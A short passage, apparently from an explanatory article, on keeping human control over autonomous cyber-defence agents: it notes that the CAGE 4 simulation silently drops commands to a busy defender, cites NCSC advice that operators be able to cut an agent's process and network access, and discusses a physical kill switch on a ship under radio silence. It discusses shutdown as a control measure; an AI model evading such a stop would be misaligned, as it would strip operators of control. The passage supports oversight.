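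A supervisor also needs a reliable way to give orders. CAGE 4 silently discards commands to a busy defender, and a real system with the same fault could drop an instruction to stop. The NCSC's interim advice is that operators should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, which Turner notes may mean cutting its network access as well as ending its process. On a ship under radio silence, only the crew could do that, and they would need a physical switch and enough training to know when to use it.
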